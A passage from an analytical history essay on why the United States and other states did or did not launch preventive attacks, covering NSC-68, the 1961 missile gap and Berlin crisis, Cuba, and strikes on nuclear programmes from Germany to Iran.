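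They also ruled out an ultimatum, writing that the United States was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to force the Soviet Union into an agreement.

NSC 68 reached these conclusions even though it expected the Soviet Union to be able to do serious damage to vital American centres by 1954, and feared that two large atomic arsenals might be "an incitement to war". Bargaining models predict preventive war under conditions close to these. NSC 68 instead recommended building up American and allied forces quickly. The paper was meant to persuade the government to rearm, and making every alternative look bad served that purpose, so there is reason to read it with caution.

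Truman gave a simpler reason in his memoirs: "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns that Truman was looking back after deterrence had become the accepted policy, and that the war plans of the late 1940s were designed mainly to win a war.

### A wasting asset

*Making Grand Strategy* (Trachtenberg 1999) gives a less peaceful account of NSC-68. It draws on an earlier article, *A "Wasting Asset"*, about how American officials responded as they began to lose their nuclear advantage. The book argues that NSC-68 was a plan to push Soviet power back by making the United States so much stronger that it could force the Soviets to retreat without fighting. Nitze later described this strategy as accepting "increased risks of general war" to get a satisfactory settlement.

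The government never carried out the plan. Secretary of State Dean Acheson shared the plan's basic outlook and, in Trachtenberg's view, might have taken a very tough line once he had the means. But the rearmament that began in late 1950 took two years to change the military balance, and by then the Truman administration was about to leave office. In January 1953 Nitze complained that the country was becoming "a sort of hedge-hog", unattractive to attack but not very worrying to anyone at a distance.

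President Eisenhower took office in January 1953 with a much larger arsenal. That September he wrote to John Foster Dulles, his secretary of state, about the cost of an endless arms race. If that cost threatened to drive the country into war or dictatorship, he wrote, the government would have to consider whether it had a duty to future generations to start a war at the best available moment. But NSC 162/2, the basic policy paper he approved in October, relied on deterring the Soviets with the threat of massive retaliation. At a press conference in August 1954, Eisenhower said he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed preventive war, and spoke of the ruined cities it would leave. His planners wrote in NSC 5440, a policy paper of December 1954, that the United States and its allies must reject preventive war.

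Trachtenberg likewise finds that the government had settled on an essentially defensive strategy by the end of 1954, and that Dulles was among those who opposed a more aggressive one. This outcome was not inevitable, since Eisenhower's letter shows that he had been willing to raise preventive war in private, although he rejected it in public.

### How much of the restraint came from doubt

Neither NSC-68 nor Truman cited doubt about when the Soviets would get the bomb as a reason for refusing to attack. If the forecasts restrained anyone before 1949, it was probably because people believed them. A president who thought the monopoly would last until 1953 had little reason to consider a desperate war in 1948. This is a plausible inference, but Houghton shows only that confidence in a long lead delayed the rebuilding of atomic intelligence, which is not evidence that Truman would otherwise have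 attacked.

Events in 1949 and 1950 provide a partial test of whether American restraint depended on overconfidence about how long the monopoly would last. The Soviet explosion in 1949 ended that confidence, and within a year Anderson and Matthews were publicly calling for war. The government still refused. Overconfidence may have limited earlier discussion of war, but restraint did not depend on it.

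Doubt about the bomb's effect is better documented, because military planners put it in writing and NSC-68 states it. In both cases, however, the best estimate was that an atomic attack alone would not win the war, not that success and failure were equally likely. As in the worked calculation, that was reason enough to refuse an open attack with serious consequences, however unsure they were. The planners' pessimism restrained the United States more clearly than their uncertainty did.

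An atomic attack looked insufficient largely because the Soviet army could occupy Western Europe whatever happened to Soviet cities, so weak conventional forces and concern for allies were part of that judgement. The influence of war-weariness is harder to trace. The American armed forces shrank rapidly after 1945, and NSC-68 assumed that most Americans would not accept preventive war, but it did not attribute this to exhaustion from the Second World War.

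Moral objections are the hardest to weigh because the drafters, who treated them as sufficient on their own, never had to choose between their principles and an attack they expected to succeed. The growth of the stockpile came closer to forcing that choice. Between 1950 and 1954 the number of American weapons rose almost sixfold and their total power more than thirtyfold, while the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953, according to Burr. If doubt about the bomb's power had been the main restraint, the case for war should have become much stronger. Eisenhower's letter suggests the temptation grew, but he did not act on it.

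That does not prove that morality prevailed, because American leaders did not know how weak the Soviet force was. Before the Soviet test, they thought the Soviets were far behind and saw little need to attack. In October 1949, weeks after the test had shown that they had underestimated the Soviet programme, Air Force intelligence overestimated it. The Soviet force barely existed, but the Air Force judged that it could already deliver atomic bombs to the northwestern United States and return. This overestimate made an American attack look more dangerous because the Soviets might retaliate, though it also made the time left to attack look shorter.

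## The missile gap and the Berlin crisis of 1961

By 1960 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in long-range missiles. The United States was actually far ahead, but its government learned this only between June and September 1961, during a confrontation over Berlin that officials feared would end in nuclear war. They therefore had an immediate reason to ask what the lead would allow them to do.

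### Counting missiles that nobody had seen

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Two months later it launched Sputnik on the same type of rocket. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the belief that he had many such missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the danger of a "missile gap".

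The American agencies that estimated the number of Soviet missiles had little evidence. John D. Gresham calls the CIA's efforts until the late 1950s "literal shots in the dark" and notes that the opinions of the armed services often took precedence over the CIA's. In 1960 analysts re-examined all the evidence on Soviet ICBMs, but the agencies' forecasts still differed widely. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, a CIA paper of May 1961, lists these 1960 forecasts. The table compares them with the two national estimates that the agencies issued jointly in 1961.

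| Estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers | For mid-to-late 1961 | For mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| National estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 | – |
| National estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

The Air Force reasoned that the Soviets had probably deployed a substantial number of their first ICBM, because it had been ready early and had performed well in tests. The Air Force also operated America's bombers and ICBMs, and a large Soviet force would have strengthened its case for more of both. That may have influenced its figures, but its argument from the test record was plausible. The other agencies also expected the Soviets to build hundreds of launchers.

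### What the satellites changed

American U-2 spy planes photographed parts of the Soviet Union until May 1960, when the Soviets shot one down. That August, the United States began receiving photographs from its CORONA satellites, which could cover much more territory. Analysts also learned what to look for. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the national estimate of 21 September, reported that launch sites in the field closely resembled installations at the Soviet test ranges. Analysts had identified five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes and found nothing in many of the areas they had previously suspected.

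*Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (June 1961) put the number of Soviet launchers at 50 to 100. On 6 September a CIA memorandum, since published by the State Department, called that number "probably too high" and reported that opinions within the agencies ranged from "a few" to 125. Two weeks later the agencies settled on 10 to 25, with the Air Force dissenting. The new maximum was half the old minimum, so the analysts had been overconfident in June, as their predecessors had been about the first Soviet bomb.

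They mistakenly inferred what the Soviets had built from what the Soviets could build. The September estimate concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs, because these were too cumbersome, and to wait for a better model.

In the new estimate, the analysts still counted 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Western Europe, and they were more confident in that figure than they had been in June. They judged that the Soviet ICBMs gravely threatened some American cities but posed only a limited threat to American nuclear forces.

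The analysts also said how much they might be missing. They had good coverage of more than half of the areas where the Soviets were most likely to put ICBMs. Four areas remained under suspicion, and the analysts had not previously suspected two of the five complexes they had just found. This coverage was enough to show that the Soviet force was small, because they could allow for a few undetected sites. But an attacker trying to destroy the force would need to know where every launcher was.

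### Kaysen's plan for a smaller first strike

In June 1961 Khrushchev demanded a settlement by December that would end the Western powers' rights in West Berlin. In August the East Germans began building the Berlin Wall. The Western allies could not hold the city with conventional forces alone, and the president's only plan for nuclear war was SIOP-62, the Single Integrated Operational Plan. At full strength it would send more than 2,200 aircraft and missiles carrying about 3,400 weapons against the Soviet Union, China and their allies. Its planners expected it to kill 54% of the Soviet population.

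Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist on the White House staff, thought no president would order this after losing a battle on the road to Berlin. In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, dated 5 September, Kaysen (1961) proposed that the military study a surprise attack by a few dozen bombers on the Soviet weapons that could reach the United States. William Smith, an Air Force major, set out the arithmetic in a summary with the same title:

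1. The targets came to 88 aiming points: 46 bomber bases, 26 staging bases through which the bombers would fly, and 16 points at no more than eight ICBM sites.
2. The staging bases could wait for a second wave, which left 62.
3. Of these, 21 were so close to another 21 that one bomber could hit both within 20 minutes, so 41 bombers would be enough.
4. A quarter of the bombers might fail to arrive, so 55 should set out.

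The bombers would fan out, cross the Soviet border at low altitude and reach their first targets within 15 minutes of one another. Kaysen thought the first wave would kill fewer than a million Soviet people, and probably not many more than 500,000. The United States would hold back most of its forces and tell Khrushchev that it would spare Soviet cities if he spared American ones.

Kaysen called the 25% loss rate "quite arbitrary", and it made no allowance for Soviet air defences. He acknowledged that the Soviets might have more missile sites than he had counted, that their bombers might have moved to other bases or already be in the air, and that their submarines might also attack. Anywhere from none to almost all of the Soviet force could survive and reach its targets. If only a few megatons fell on American cities, between 5 and 13 million people would die, largely because New York and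 Chicago were so densely populated. Even so, Kaysen saw "a fair probability of achieving a substantial measure of success".

The new photographs probably helped produce this plan. Kaysen's figure of at most eight missile sites would have been hard to defend a year earlier, when the CIA expected 150 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. But the study came 16 days before the September estimate, and Kaysen still assumed 52 Soviet ICBMs when calculating possible damage to the United States. Bomber and staging bases made up 72 of the 88 aiming points, so most of the plan did not depend on the missile count.

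The United States had also planned for a possible first strike before it knew about its lead. SIOP-62, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved in December 1960, already included an option to attack preemptively. The better intelligence made it easier to imagine a small first strike that might avoid both the slaughter of Soviet civilians and a full Soviet reply. Kaysen proposed this for a war that had already begun in Europe, not as a preventive attack to preserve the American lead.

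### Would the attack get everything?

On 13 September the Joint Chiefs briefed Kennedy on the existing war plan. In *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961) they told him to expect some Soviet long-range weapons to strike the United States under any circumstances, even if the United States attacked first. They said that concentrating on military targets might not reduce the damage much, and that the Soviets might not recognise such an attack as limited. But they said American losses would depend above all on whether the United States struck first or second.

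Six days later Kennedy sent questions to General Thomas Power, who commanded the country's nuclear bombers and long-range missiles. General Maxwell Taylor, his military adviser, had proposed the questions, and *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer, September 19* lists them. Censors have removed almost all of one question. According to *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr 2001), Kennedy asked whether a limited first strike was feasible. Another question was whether the first wave would be too large to achieve surprise if it also targeted the medium-range missiles that such an attack would leave facing Europe. Kennedy also asked whether he could stop an attack once it had begun, and how vulnerable the country would be if its bombers took off on a false alarm.

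These questions are about whether an attack could be complete and whether the president could control it. They barely address whether the United States was ahead.

Power met Kennedy on 20 September, the day before the new estimate appeared. The record in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume VIII, National Security Policy* shows that Power did not trust the low count. He said that the United States had usable photographs of only 10% of the Soviet Union, and that analysts had found 20 ICBM pads in that part, so there might be many times more elsewhere. Taylor and General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, disputed both the figure and the inference. Power's 10% also can't be compared directly with the analysts' "more than 50 percent", which covered only the areas where ICBMs were likely to be. Much of the Soviet Union was too far from railways to be a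 plausible site for such large missiles.

Power told Kennedy that the danger of a Soviet surprise attack was greatest then and during the coming year. He said that if general nuclear war was inevitable, the United States should strike first, presumably after locating the essential targets. The commander least convinced of the American lead was therefore also the one who recommended striking first. His doubt that the United States was ahead made an attack seem both more urgent and less likely to work, because the Soviets might have many hidden missiles, and he wanted more U-2 flights to find them.

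Kennedy asked how quickly the Soviets could launch. A week later Lemnitzer reported that they could launch in 5 to 10 minutes if the crews were on alert and the missiles fuelled, but would need up to three hours from routine standby. The bombers in Kaysen's plan would need 15 minutes to hit their first targets. They might hit a force on standby before it could launch, but a crisis grave enough to justify the raid would probably have put the Soviet crews on alert.

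Kaysen's smaller raid would have had difficulty hitting all 88 of its aiming points, as a rough calculation shows. SIOP-62's planners expected an average chance of 87% that at least one weapon would explode on each of that plan's aiming points. If Kaysen's raid did equally well, and its results at different points were independent, it would miss about 11 of the 88 and have roughly a 1 in 200,000 chance of hitting them all. Even with a 99% chance at each point, the chance of hitting all 88 would be only 41%.

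At 87%, the raid would miss about two of the 16 aiming points at missile sites. Missing a staging base might not matter, but Kaysen assumed that each Soviet ICBM carried seven megatons, so one surviving missile might be enough to kill millions of Americans. In terms of the worked calculation, the required lead was close to perfect, and good evidence that the Soviets had few missiles was not enough to provide it. Advanced AI might make it easier to find the remaining targets.

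Paul Nitze, by then an assistant secretary of defence, did not think the attack had to be complete. At a White House meeting on 10 October, he argued against starting with limited nuclear strikes because they would tempt the Soviets to launch an all-out attack. *America's Cold Warrior* recounts that he said the United States should seriously consider striking first on a large scale if it was moving towards nuclear war. He said it could then "in some real sense be victorious", but might lose if the Soviets struck first. His position was close to the preemption that *NSC 68* had accepted. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, disagreed with him.

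### Why the plan stayed on paper

The day after that meeting, Lemnitzer replied to Kaysen's criticisms. He thought SIOP-62 far better than any earlier plan and promised more flexibility in the next one. He did not object to striking first, but he did not offer to prepare Kaysen's limited first strike. Burr reads this as a tacit rejection, which left Kennedy with no alternative to a massive attack.

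The documents provide much stronger evidence that officials doubted an attack would be complete than that this doubt decided the matter. Kaysen, Power and the Joint Chiefs all expressed versions of the doubt in writing or to the president. But the short record of 20 September contains no comment from Kennedy on Power's advice, and his questions show what worried him but not what he would have done if the answers had been reassuring.

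Kaysen did not know whether any Soviet weapons would survive, whereas the Joint Chiefs expected some to get through. A president who believed the Chiefs faced a probable disaster rather than an uncertain one. As with the Harmon Report in 1949, pessimism about the result may have discouraged an attack more than uncertainty did.

Kennedy may also never have come close enough to a decision for either to matter. The attack was planned for a war in which Western troops were losing, and no such war broke out. Khrushchev withdrew his deadline on 17 October, less than a week after Lemnitzer's reply. By then he and Kennedy were exchanging private letters seeking a settlement.

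Historians differ on how seriously the Kennedy administration considered a first strike during the Berlin crisis. Schwarz (2013), in *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*, writes that the administration "strongly considered" one. Burr writes that Kennedy and his aides considered it briefly, and that Kennedy was more interested in ways to avoid using nuclear weapons at all. Burr's account fits the records better, since none of them shows Kennedy ordering preparations for Kaysen's attack. But on 23 October Kennedy approved a sequence of responses to a conflict over Berlin whose last steps were selective nuclear strikes and then general nuclear war.

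His concern for Europe is harder to separate from doubt about the attack. Even a perfect strike on the weapons that could reach America would have left hundreds of medium-range missiles that could hit the allies. Kaysen hoped that a threat to Soviet cities would deter Khrushchev from firing them, but admitted that this was speculation. The better photographs made this problem look more certain by confirming that the missiles were there.

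### Telling Moscow

Four days after Khrushchev dropped his deadline, Deputy Secretary of Defence Roswell Gilpatric gave a speech that Kennedy had approved to a group of business leaders. Gilpatric did not reveal how few Soviet ICBMs the United States had counted, but he said that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that the Americans had to believe the Kremlin's boasts. He said American forces could retaliate so heavily that an enemy who provoked them would be committing "an act of self-destruction". Kempe, in *Berlin 1961*, describes the speech as calling Khrushchev's bluff.

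Khrushchev had always known that he had few missiles. He learned from the speech that the US government knew it too, and that he could no longer frighten it with a large force he did not have.

Nitze was sure that American superiority had made Khrushchev back down, and some scholars who study nuclear crises statistically also count Berlin as a victory for the stronger side. Others question whether anyone won, since the Wall stayed up and stopped the flight of East Germans to the West. *America's Cold Warrior* notes that the American advantage was much the same in October 1961 as it had been in 1958, when Khrushchev started the crisis, and in the summer of 1961, when he approved the Wall.

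A change in what the two sides knew might explain the timing better than the balance of forces does. But the speech came too late to explain why Khrushchev withdrew his deadline. It also did not end the danger, since American and Soviet tanks confronted each other in Berlin six days later.

The speech may also have helped bring Soviet missiles to Cuba in 1962. Once the bluff had failed, Khrushchev urgently needed real missiles that could hit the United States. He was short of ICBMs but had plenty of medium-range missiles, which could reach American cities from Cuba. Schwarz argues more broadly that American superiority and the Jupiter missiles Kennedy had deployed near the Soviet Union led Moscow to suspect that Washington found a first strike attractive.

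This is plausible, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the speech. Khrushchev would have known about the Jupiters and the American bombers without it. He also had another motive, protecting Cuba, because the United States had backed an invasion there in April 1961 and was still trying to weaken Fidel Castro's government. At most, the speech ended his ability to bluff about Soviet missiles and so made real ones more valuable.

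In August 1962, when Soviet ships were already carrying missiles to Cuba, several of Kennedy's senior advisers reported that the Soviets had been cautious while their nuclear strength "existed mainly in their opponents' minds". The advisers thought the Soviets might reassess the risks as that strength became real, but doubted that they would abandon caution.

### From Cuba to the 1963 briefing

The fear of missing a few weapons came up again in October 1962, when the targets were much easier to reach. American planes had photographed missile sites in Cuba, 90 miles from Florida, and many of Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb them. On 21 October General Walter Sweeney, head of the Air Force's Tactical Air Command, described a plan for hundreds of sorties on the first day but said he could not guarantee destroying all the missiles, according to McNamara's notes of the meeting, as described by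 the National Security Archive (2024). The next day Kennedy announced a naval quarantine instead.

Here the doubt reached the president just before he made a real decision, so this is better evidence of its influence than anything from the Berlin crisis. It is not proof, though, because Kennedy had other reasons to prefer a quarantine, including the risk that the Soviets would retaliate in Berlin. The advisers were right to suspect that they did not know everything. *America's Cold Warrior* concludes that stronger American action against Cuba would have led the Soviets to use nuclear weapons against American forces there.

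Kennedy got his clearest answer about a first strike in September 1963. The Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a military group that assessed the likely results of nuclear war, briefed him and the National Security Council on its latest study. According to the official record of the meeting, he asked whether American losses would be unacceptable even if the United States attacked first. General Leon Johnson, who directed the subcommittee's staff, said they would be, because enough Soviet weapons would survive to cause such losses. Kennedy concluded that preemption was not possible for the United States.

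The same subcommittee had briefed him in July 1961, during the Berlin crisis. The American Prospect (1994) argued from a record of that briefing that military planners expected an opportunity for a successful first strike in late 1963, because the United States was rapidly increasing its lead in land-based missiles. But the subcommittee often studied what a Soviet attack would do to the United States, so a scenario set in 1963 may not have been a plan to start a war then.

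If the planners did expect such an opportunity, it had gone by the time the date arrived. The United States still had far more nuclear weapons, but the Soviets had been adding missiles, as the September 1961 estimate had predicted. In 1961 Kaysen had allowed that none of the Soviet force might survive a first strike. An adviser who favoured attacking could have used that possibility to argue for a strike, but Johnson's answer gave no basis for such an argument.

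## Attacks on suspected nuclear programmes, 1942 to 2026

In September 1963, Kennedy concluded that the United States could not preempt the Soviet Union. That same month, he was discussing a commando raid on China's nuclear plants. China had not yet built a bomb, so it could not retaliate with one. No government went ahead with a preemptive attack in the early Cold War cases, but governments have attacked nuclear programmes at China's stage many times. For several of these attacks, we can now compare what the attacker believed with what was true.

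### What the statistics measure

Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Many were repeated raids in the same few conflicts. Grouped by attacker and target, they form six pairs up to 2007: the Allies against Germany, Iran against Iraq, Iraq against Iran, Israel against Iraq, Israel against Syria, and the United States, sometimes with Britain, against Iraq.

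In at least seven other pairs of countries, one government seriously considered attacking the other's nuclear programme but did not do so. India and Pakistan each considered attacking the other. The other cases were Egypt against Israel, the Soviet Union against South Africa, the United States against China, and both the United States and South Korea against North Korea. India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant but called it off at the last minute.

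Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, tested what made states attack, or seriously consider attacking, nuclear programmes between 1941 and 2000. Earlier violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the target state, and divergent foreign policy interests each raised the likelihood. The coefficient for violent conflict was 2.845 (standard error 1.006, 95% range about 0.9 to 4.8), so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Fox and colleagues later got the same result from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but not the choice of cases.

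In a 2009 version of the study, Fuhrmann and Kreps also challenged the idea that expected retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. Individual cases suggest that both sometimes matter. Fuhrmann finds that the United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because it expected severe military consequences, and that Indian officials feared worldwide condemnation. The statistics may not reflect some of this deterrence, because a government that expects the consequences to be too severe may never seriously consider an attack.

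None of the three factors measures how unsure the attacker was. Autocracy comes closest, since autocratic governments tend to be secretive. President George W. Bush gave Iran's "non-transparent" government as a reason not to let it have nuclear weapons. But states may also attack autocracies for fear that they would use nuclear weapons recklessly, which is how Fuhrmann and Kreps explain their finding. A measure of autocracy cannot separate that fear from ignorance about the programme.

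Later quantitative work is more relevant to the question. Sobek, Foster and Robison find that a state runs a greater risk of armed conflict as it gets closer to acquiring nuclear weapons, but they measure the programme's actual progress, not what its opponents believed. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe argue that a programme's progress and the intelligence estimates of it explain how most of these confrontations turned out. Their explanation includes the attacker's beliefs, but believing that a bomb is near is different from being unsure whether it is.

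Their model does show how doubt could lead to an attack. Suppose an early-stage programme has a 20% chance each year of reaching an advanced stage, and an advanced programme has a 30% chance each year of producing a bomb. By their formula, an observer with no news of the programme's stage should put the chance that it is advanced at 15% after one year and 40% after five. The figure never exceeds 58%, because a programme that had been advanced for long would probably have produced a bomb by then. An observer that required a 60% chance before attacking would therefore never attack without news. One willing to attack at 40% would do so after five years, even though there would be a 60% chance that the programme was still at the early stage.

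In the appendix to *A Dynamic Theory*, Bas and Coe find that better monitoring makes the observer wait longer and reduces these mistaken wars. But unless monitoring is very poor to begin with, improving it generally makes war more likely overall, because the observer more often detects a programme that really is advanced.

Selection bias limits what these comparisons can show. A state that gives up the bomb because it expects to be caught is not attacked and may never enter the data. Attackers also choose targets they can find and destroy. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) notes that Israel succeeded against Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 because each had concentrated its facilities in one place. The recorded attacks may therefore understate how often governments doubted what they knew about their targets, because those with more doubt may have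 dropped their plans.

Most attacks also took place during wars. As of 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps had counted only two peacetime attacks since 1941, both by Israel. A state already at war has much less to lose from a failed raid than a state that might start a war by launching one.

### What attackers believed and what was true

The table compares what governments believed in seven episodes, including two decisions not to attack.

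| Case | Belief about the programme | Confidence | What was true | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1942–44 | Germany might build a bomb first | Unsure, but feared the worst | Germany was far behind | The Allies attacked heavy-water production |
| China, 1963–64 | A plutonium bomb was likely within a year or two | Low on the date, high on plutonium | China tested a uranium bomb in October 1964 | The United States held back |
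| Iraq, 1981 | The Osirak reactor would give Iraq bombs | The prime minister was sure, but advisers disagreed | Iraq was not close to a bomb | Israel bombed the reactor |
| Iraq, 2003 | Iraq had revived its programme | High on the programme, moderate on the date, with a dissent | Iraq had ended its programme in 1991 | The United States and its allies invaded |
| Syria, 2007 | Syria was building a reactor | High on the reactor, low in Washington on a weapons programme | The reactor existed but was not yet running | Israel bombed it, and the United States declined to |
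| Iran, June 2025 | Iran had material for several bombs | High on the material, divided on intentions | No public proof of a decision to build a bomb | Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites |
| Iran, 2026 | Iran was trying to rebuild, according to President Trump | American intelligence reported no effort to rebuild enrichment | Not settled publicly | The United States and Israel attacked again |

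States sometimes held false beliefs with high confidence, and some attacked even though they were unsure of their beliefs. The individual cases help explain why.

### Germany

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938, and many Allied scientists feared that Germany had a head start on a bomb. Germany needed heavy water for its reactor experiments, and its main source was the Norsk Hydro plant in occupied Norway. British commandos failed to reach the plant in 1942, but Norwegian commandos damaged it in February 1943. That November, according to Fuhrmann, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on it, setting production back by a few months. When Germany tried to move the remaining heavy water out of Norway in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it.

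The Allies did not have good evidence of how far behind Germany was until November 1944, nine months after the sinking of the ferry, when American investigators found German scientists' papers in Strasbourg. Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*, notes that Houghton considers the wartime intelligence effort against Germany "immensely successful". The effort did eventually establish how far behind Germany was, but too late to affect the attacks in Norway.

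This case is good support for the claim that doubt encourages attack. The Allies had reason to act even without believing that Germany would probably succeed, because being wrong about a German bomb could have lost them the war. A failed raid would kill some people, and the sinking of the ferry did too, but a raid could not start a war that was already under way. It therefore resembled the sabotage in the worked calculation more than the open attack. But the Allies feared that they were behind, so this is not a case of a leader defending a known advantage.

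### China

The United States had an enormous nuclear advantage over China, so its position in this case was closer to a leader's. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, describe how American officials estimated when China would first test a nuclear weapon and what they considered doing to prevent it.

| Date of estimate | Forecast of the first Chinese test |
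|---|---|
| December 1960 | Most probably in 1963 |
| April 1962 | Early 1963 at the earliest, but probably after 1963, perhaps by several years |
| July 1963 | Early 1964 at the earliest, but later in 1964 or in 1965 if normal difficulties arose |
| 26 August 1964 | After the end of 1964 |
| 15 October 1964 | Possible at any time, and expected within six to eight months |

China tested its bomb on 16 October 1964. The July 1963 forecast included the right date but wrongly assumed a plutonium bomb. Analysts expected plutonium because the other nuclear powers had all started with it, and they mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. The bomb instead used uranium from an enrichment plant at Lanzhou. When that plant was only months from producing enough uranium for a weapon, American officials thought it was less than half the necessary size. Taiwan's intelligence services reported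 that Lanzhou was active, but nobody in Washington seems to have taken the report seriously.

In August 1964 better satellite images showed that a Chinese test site would be ready within two months. The analysts still wrongly predicted no test that year, because they thought Baotou could not have made enough plutonium. In 1963 they had acknowledged more uncertainty, writing that they could not judge the programme with "any very high degree of confidence" and that an undiscovered reactor might allow a test at any time.

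Kennedy considered attacking despite these gaps. He reportedly mused that an "anonymous airplane" might destroy China's facilities. In July 1963 he had an envoy sound out Khrushchev about joint action or action by the United States alone, but Khrushchev was not interested. That September, Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed sending commandos. Kennedy asked whether China would shoot down the planes carrying them, and said he wanted to avoid another operation "based more on hope than on realistic appraisals", like the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. A raid that destroyed only Baotou would have left Lanzhou producing uranium for the bomb.

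In April 1964, Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, wrote the most thorough American study of an attack on China's nuclear programme. He warned that the United States might not have identified all the relevant targets, that even a successful attack might delay the programme by only four or five years, and that China could retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He had already concluded in earlier work that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of military power in Asia, so preventing it did not justify great political damage or military risk. The case for restraint therefore did not depend on doubt about the targets, although that doubt strengthened it.

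Doubt about the date seems to have mattered even less. In mid-September 1964 the director of the CIA told NATO that China would test within 60 days. At about the same time, President Lyndon Johnson approved his senior advisers' recommendation to let the test happen rather than attack unprovoked and without Soviet help. American officials became less interested in attacking as the test approached, contrary to Bas and Coe's model. By then Johnson had become president. He was facing an election and was determined to avoid a war with China, and officials had looked more closely at what a Chinese bomb would change.

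### Iraq

Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister in 1981, had a much more alarming view of what a rival's bomb would mean. After Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor, he said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have produced "three, four, five bombs" and that Israel would have been lost. Others in the government were less convinced, and the heads of foreign and military intelligence had opposed the raid. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and international inspections should have made it difficult to use for weapons.

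Israel may have been unsure when Iraq could build a bomb, but it knew where the reactor was. It also had a reason to attack before the reactor started running, because bombing it after that could spread radioactive material. American officials had faced the same problem with China. In late 1963 they arranged for a spy plane with an infrared camera to fly over the supposed reactor at Baotou and find out whether it was already running, and therefore off limits to attack, but the flight failed. A deadline such as a reactor's start-up can make a government act before its intelligence improves, even if the bomb is years away.

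Fuhrmann and Kreps point out that France refused to give Iraq's nuclear programme any more help after the raid. But Iraq then put much more effort into secretly enriching uranium. During the 1991 Gulf War, some of its nuclear facilities escaped American bombing, partly because the United States did not know they existed or where they were.

That surprise contributed to American analysts overestimating Iraq's programme before the 2003 invasion. They had missed much of it before 1991 and were reluctant to be reassured by a lack of evidence. International inspectors could have told them more, but left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and did not return for almost four years. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq was continuing its nuclear programme, and with moderate confidence that it would probably have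 a weapon by 2007 to 2009. The State Department's analysts dissented. Investigators found after the invasion that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991.

President Bush used the uncertainty as an argument for acting. In an October 2002 speech he asked how close Iraq was to a nuclear weapon and answered, "we don't know exactly, and that's the problem." He added that the United States could not wait for final proof. His argument closely matches the claim that doubt about a rival's progress pushes a stronger state to attack. Debs and Monteiro apply their model of hidden arming to the Iraq War.

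However, the administration was unsure only about how far Iraq's nuclear programme had advanced. It was confident that the programme existed, and it had other reasons for war, including suspected chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and by March 2003 had reported finding no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States invaded less than two weeks after their March report, whereas in Bas and Coe's model an observer waits after learning that a programme is still at an early stage.

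An article in Good Authority, a political science publication, found that since the 1960s intelligence agencies had underestimated countries' nuclear progress ten times as often as they had overestimated it. It describes the 2003 estimate as a major exception. A leader who knew this record might reasonably suspect that a rival was closer to a bomb than the analysts thought, and so be more tempted to attack. In 2003, correcting for the usual error would have made a bad estimate worse.

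### Syria

In 2007 Israel discovered a reactor that Syria was building at al Kibar with North Korean help, and Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. American intelligence agencies had high confidence that it was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a nuclear weapons programme, because they had not found the other facilities such a programme would need. Bush declined, and Israel destroyed the reactor that September.

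Bush's memoir gives doubt about a weapons programme as a reason for refusing to bomb the Syrian reactor. It describes the bombing as militarily straightforward, but Fuhrmann quotes Bush's concern that attacking a sovereign country without warning would cause "severe blowback". Bush had treated uncertainty as a reason to invade Iraq, and the failure to find the expected weapons there probably made him more cautious about Syria. The American and Israeli governments had much the same evidence about the reactor and differed more in how much they feared a mistake. Israel had fought several wars with Syria and thought a Syrian bomb would threaten its existence.

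### Iran

In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than media coverage implied, because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly and Iran had spread its programme over several sites, some of which might be secret. By 2025 the two countries had exchanged direct strikes, in April and October 2024, but Iran's programme was still dispersed and some sites might still have been secret.

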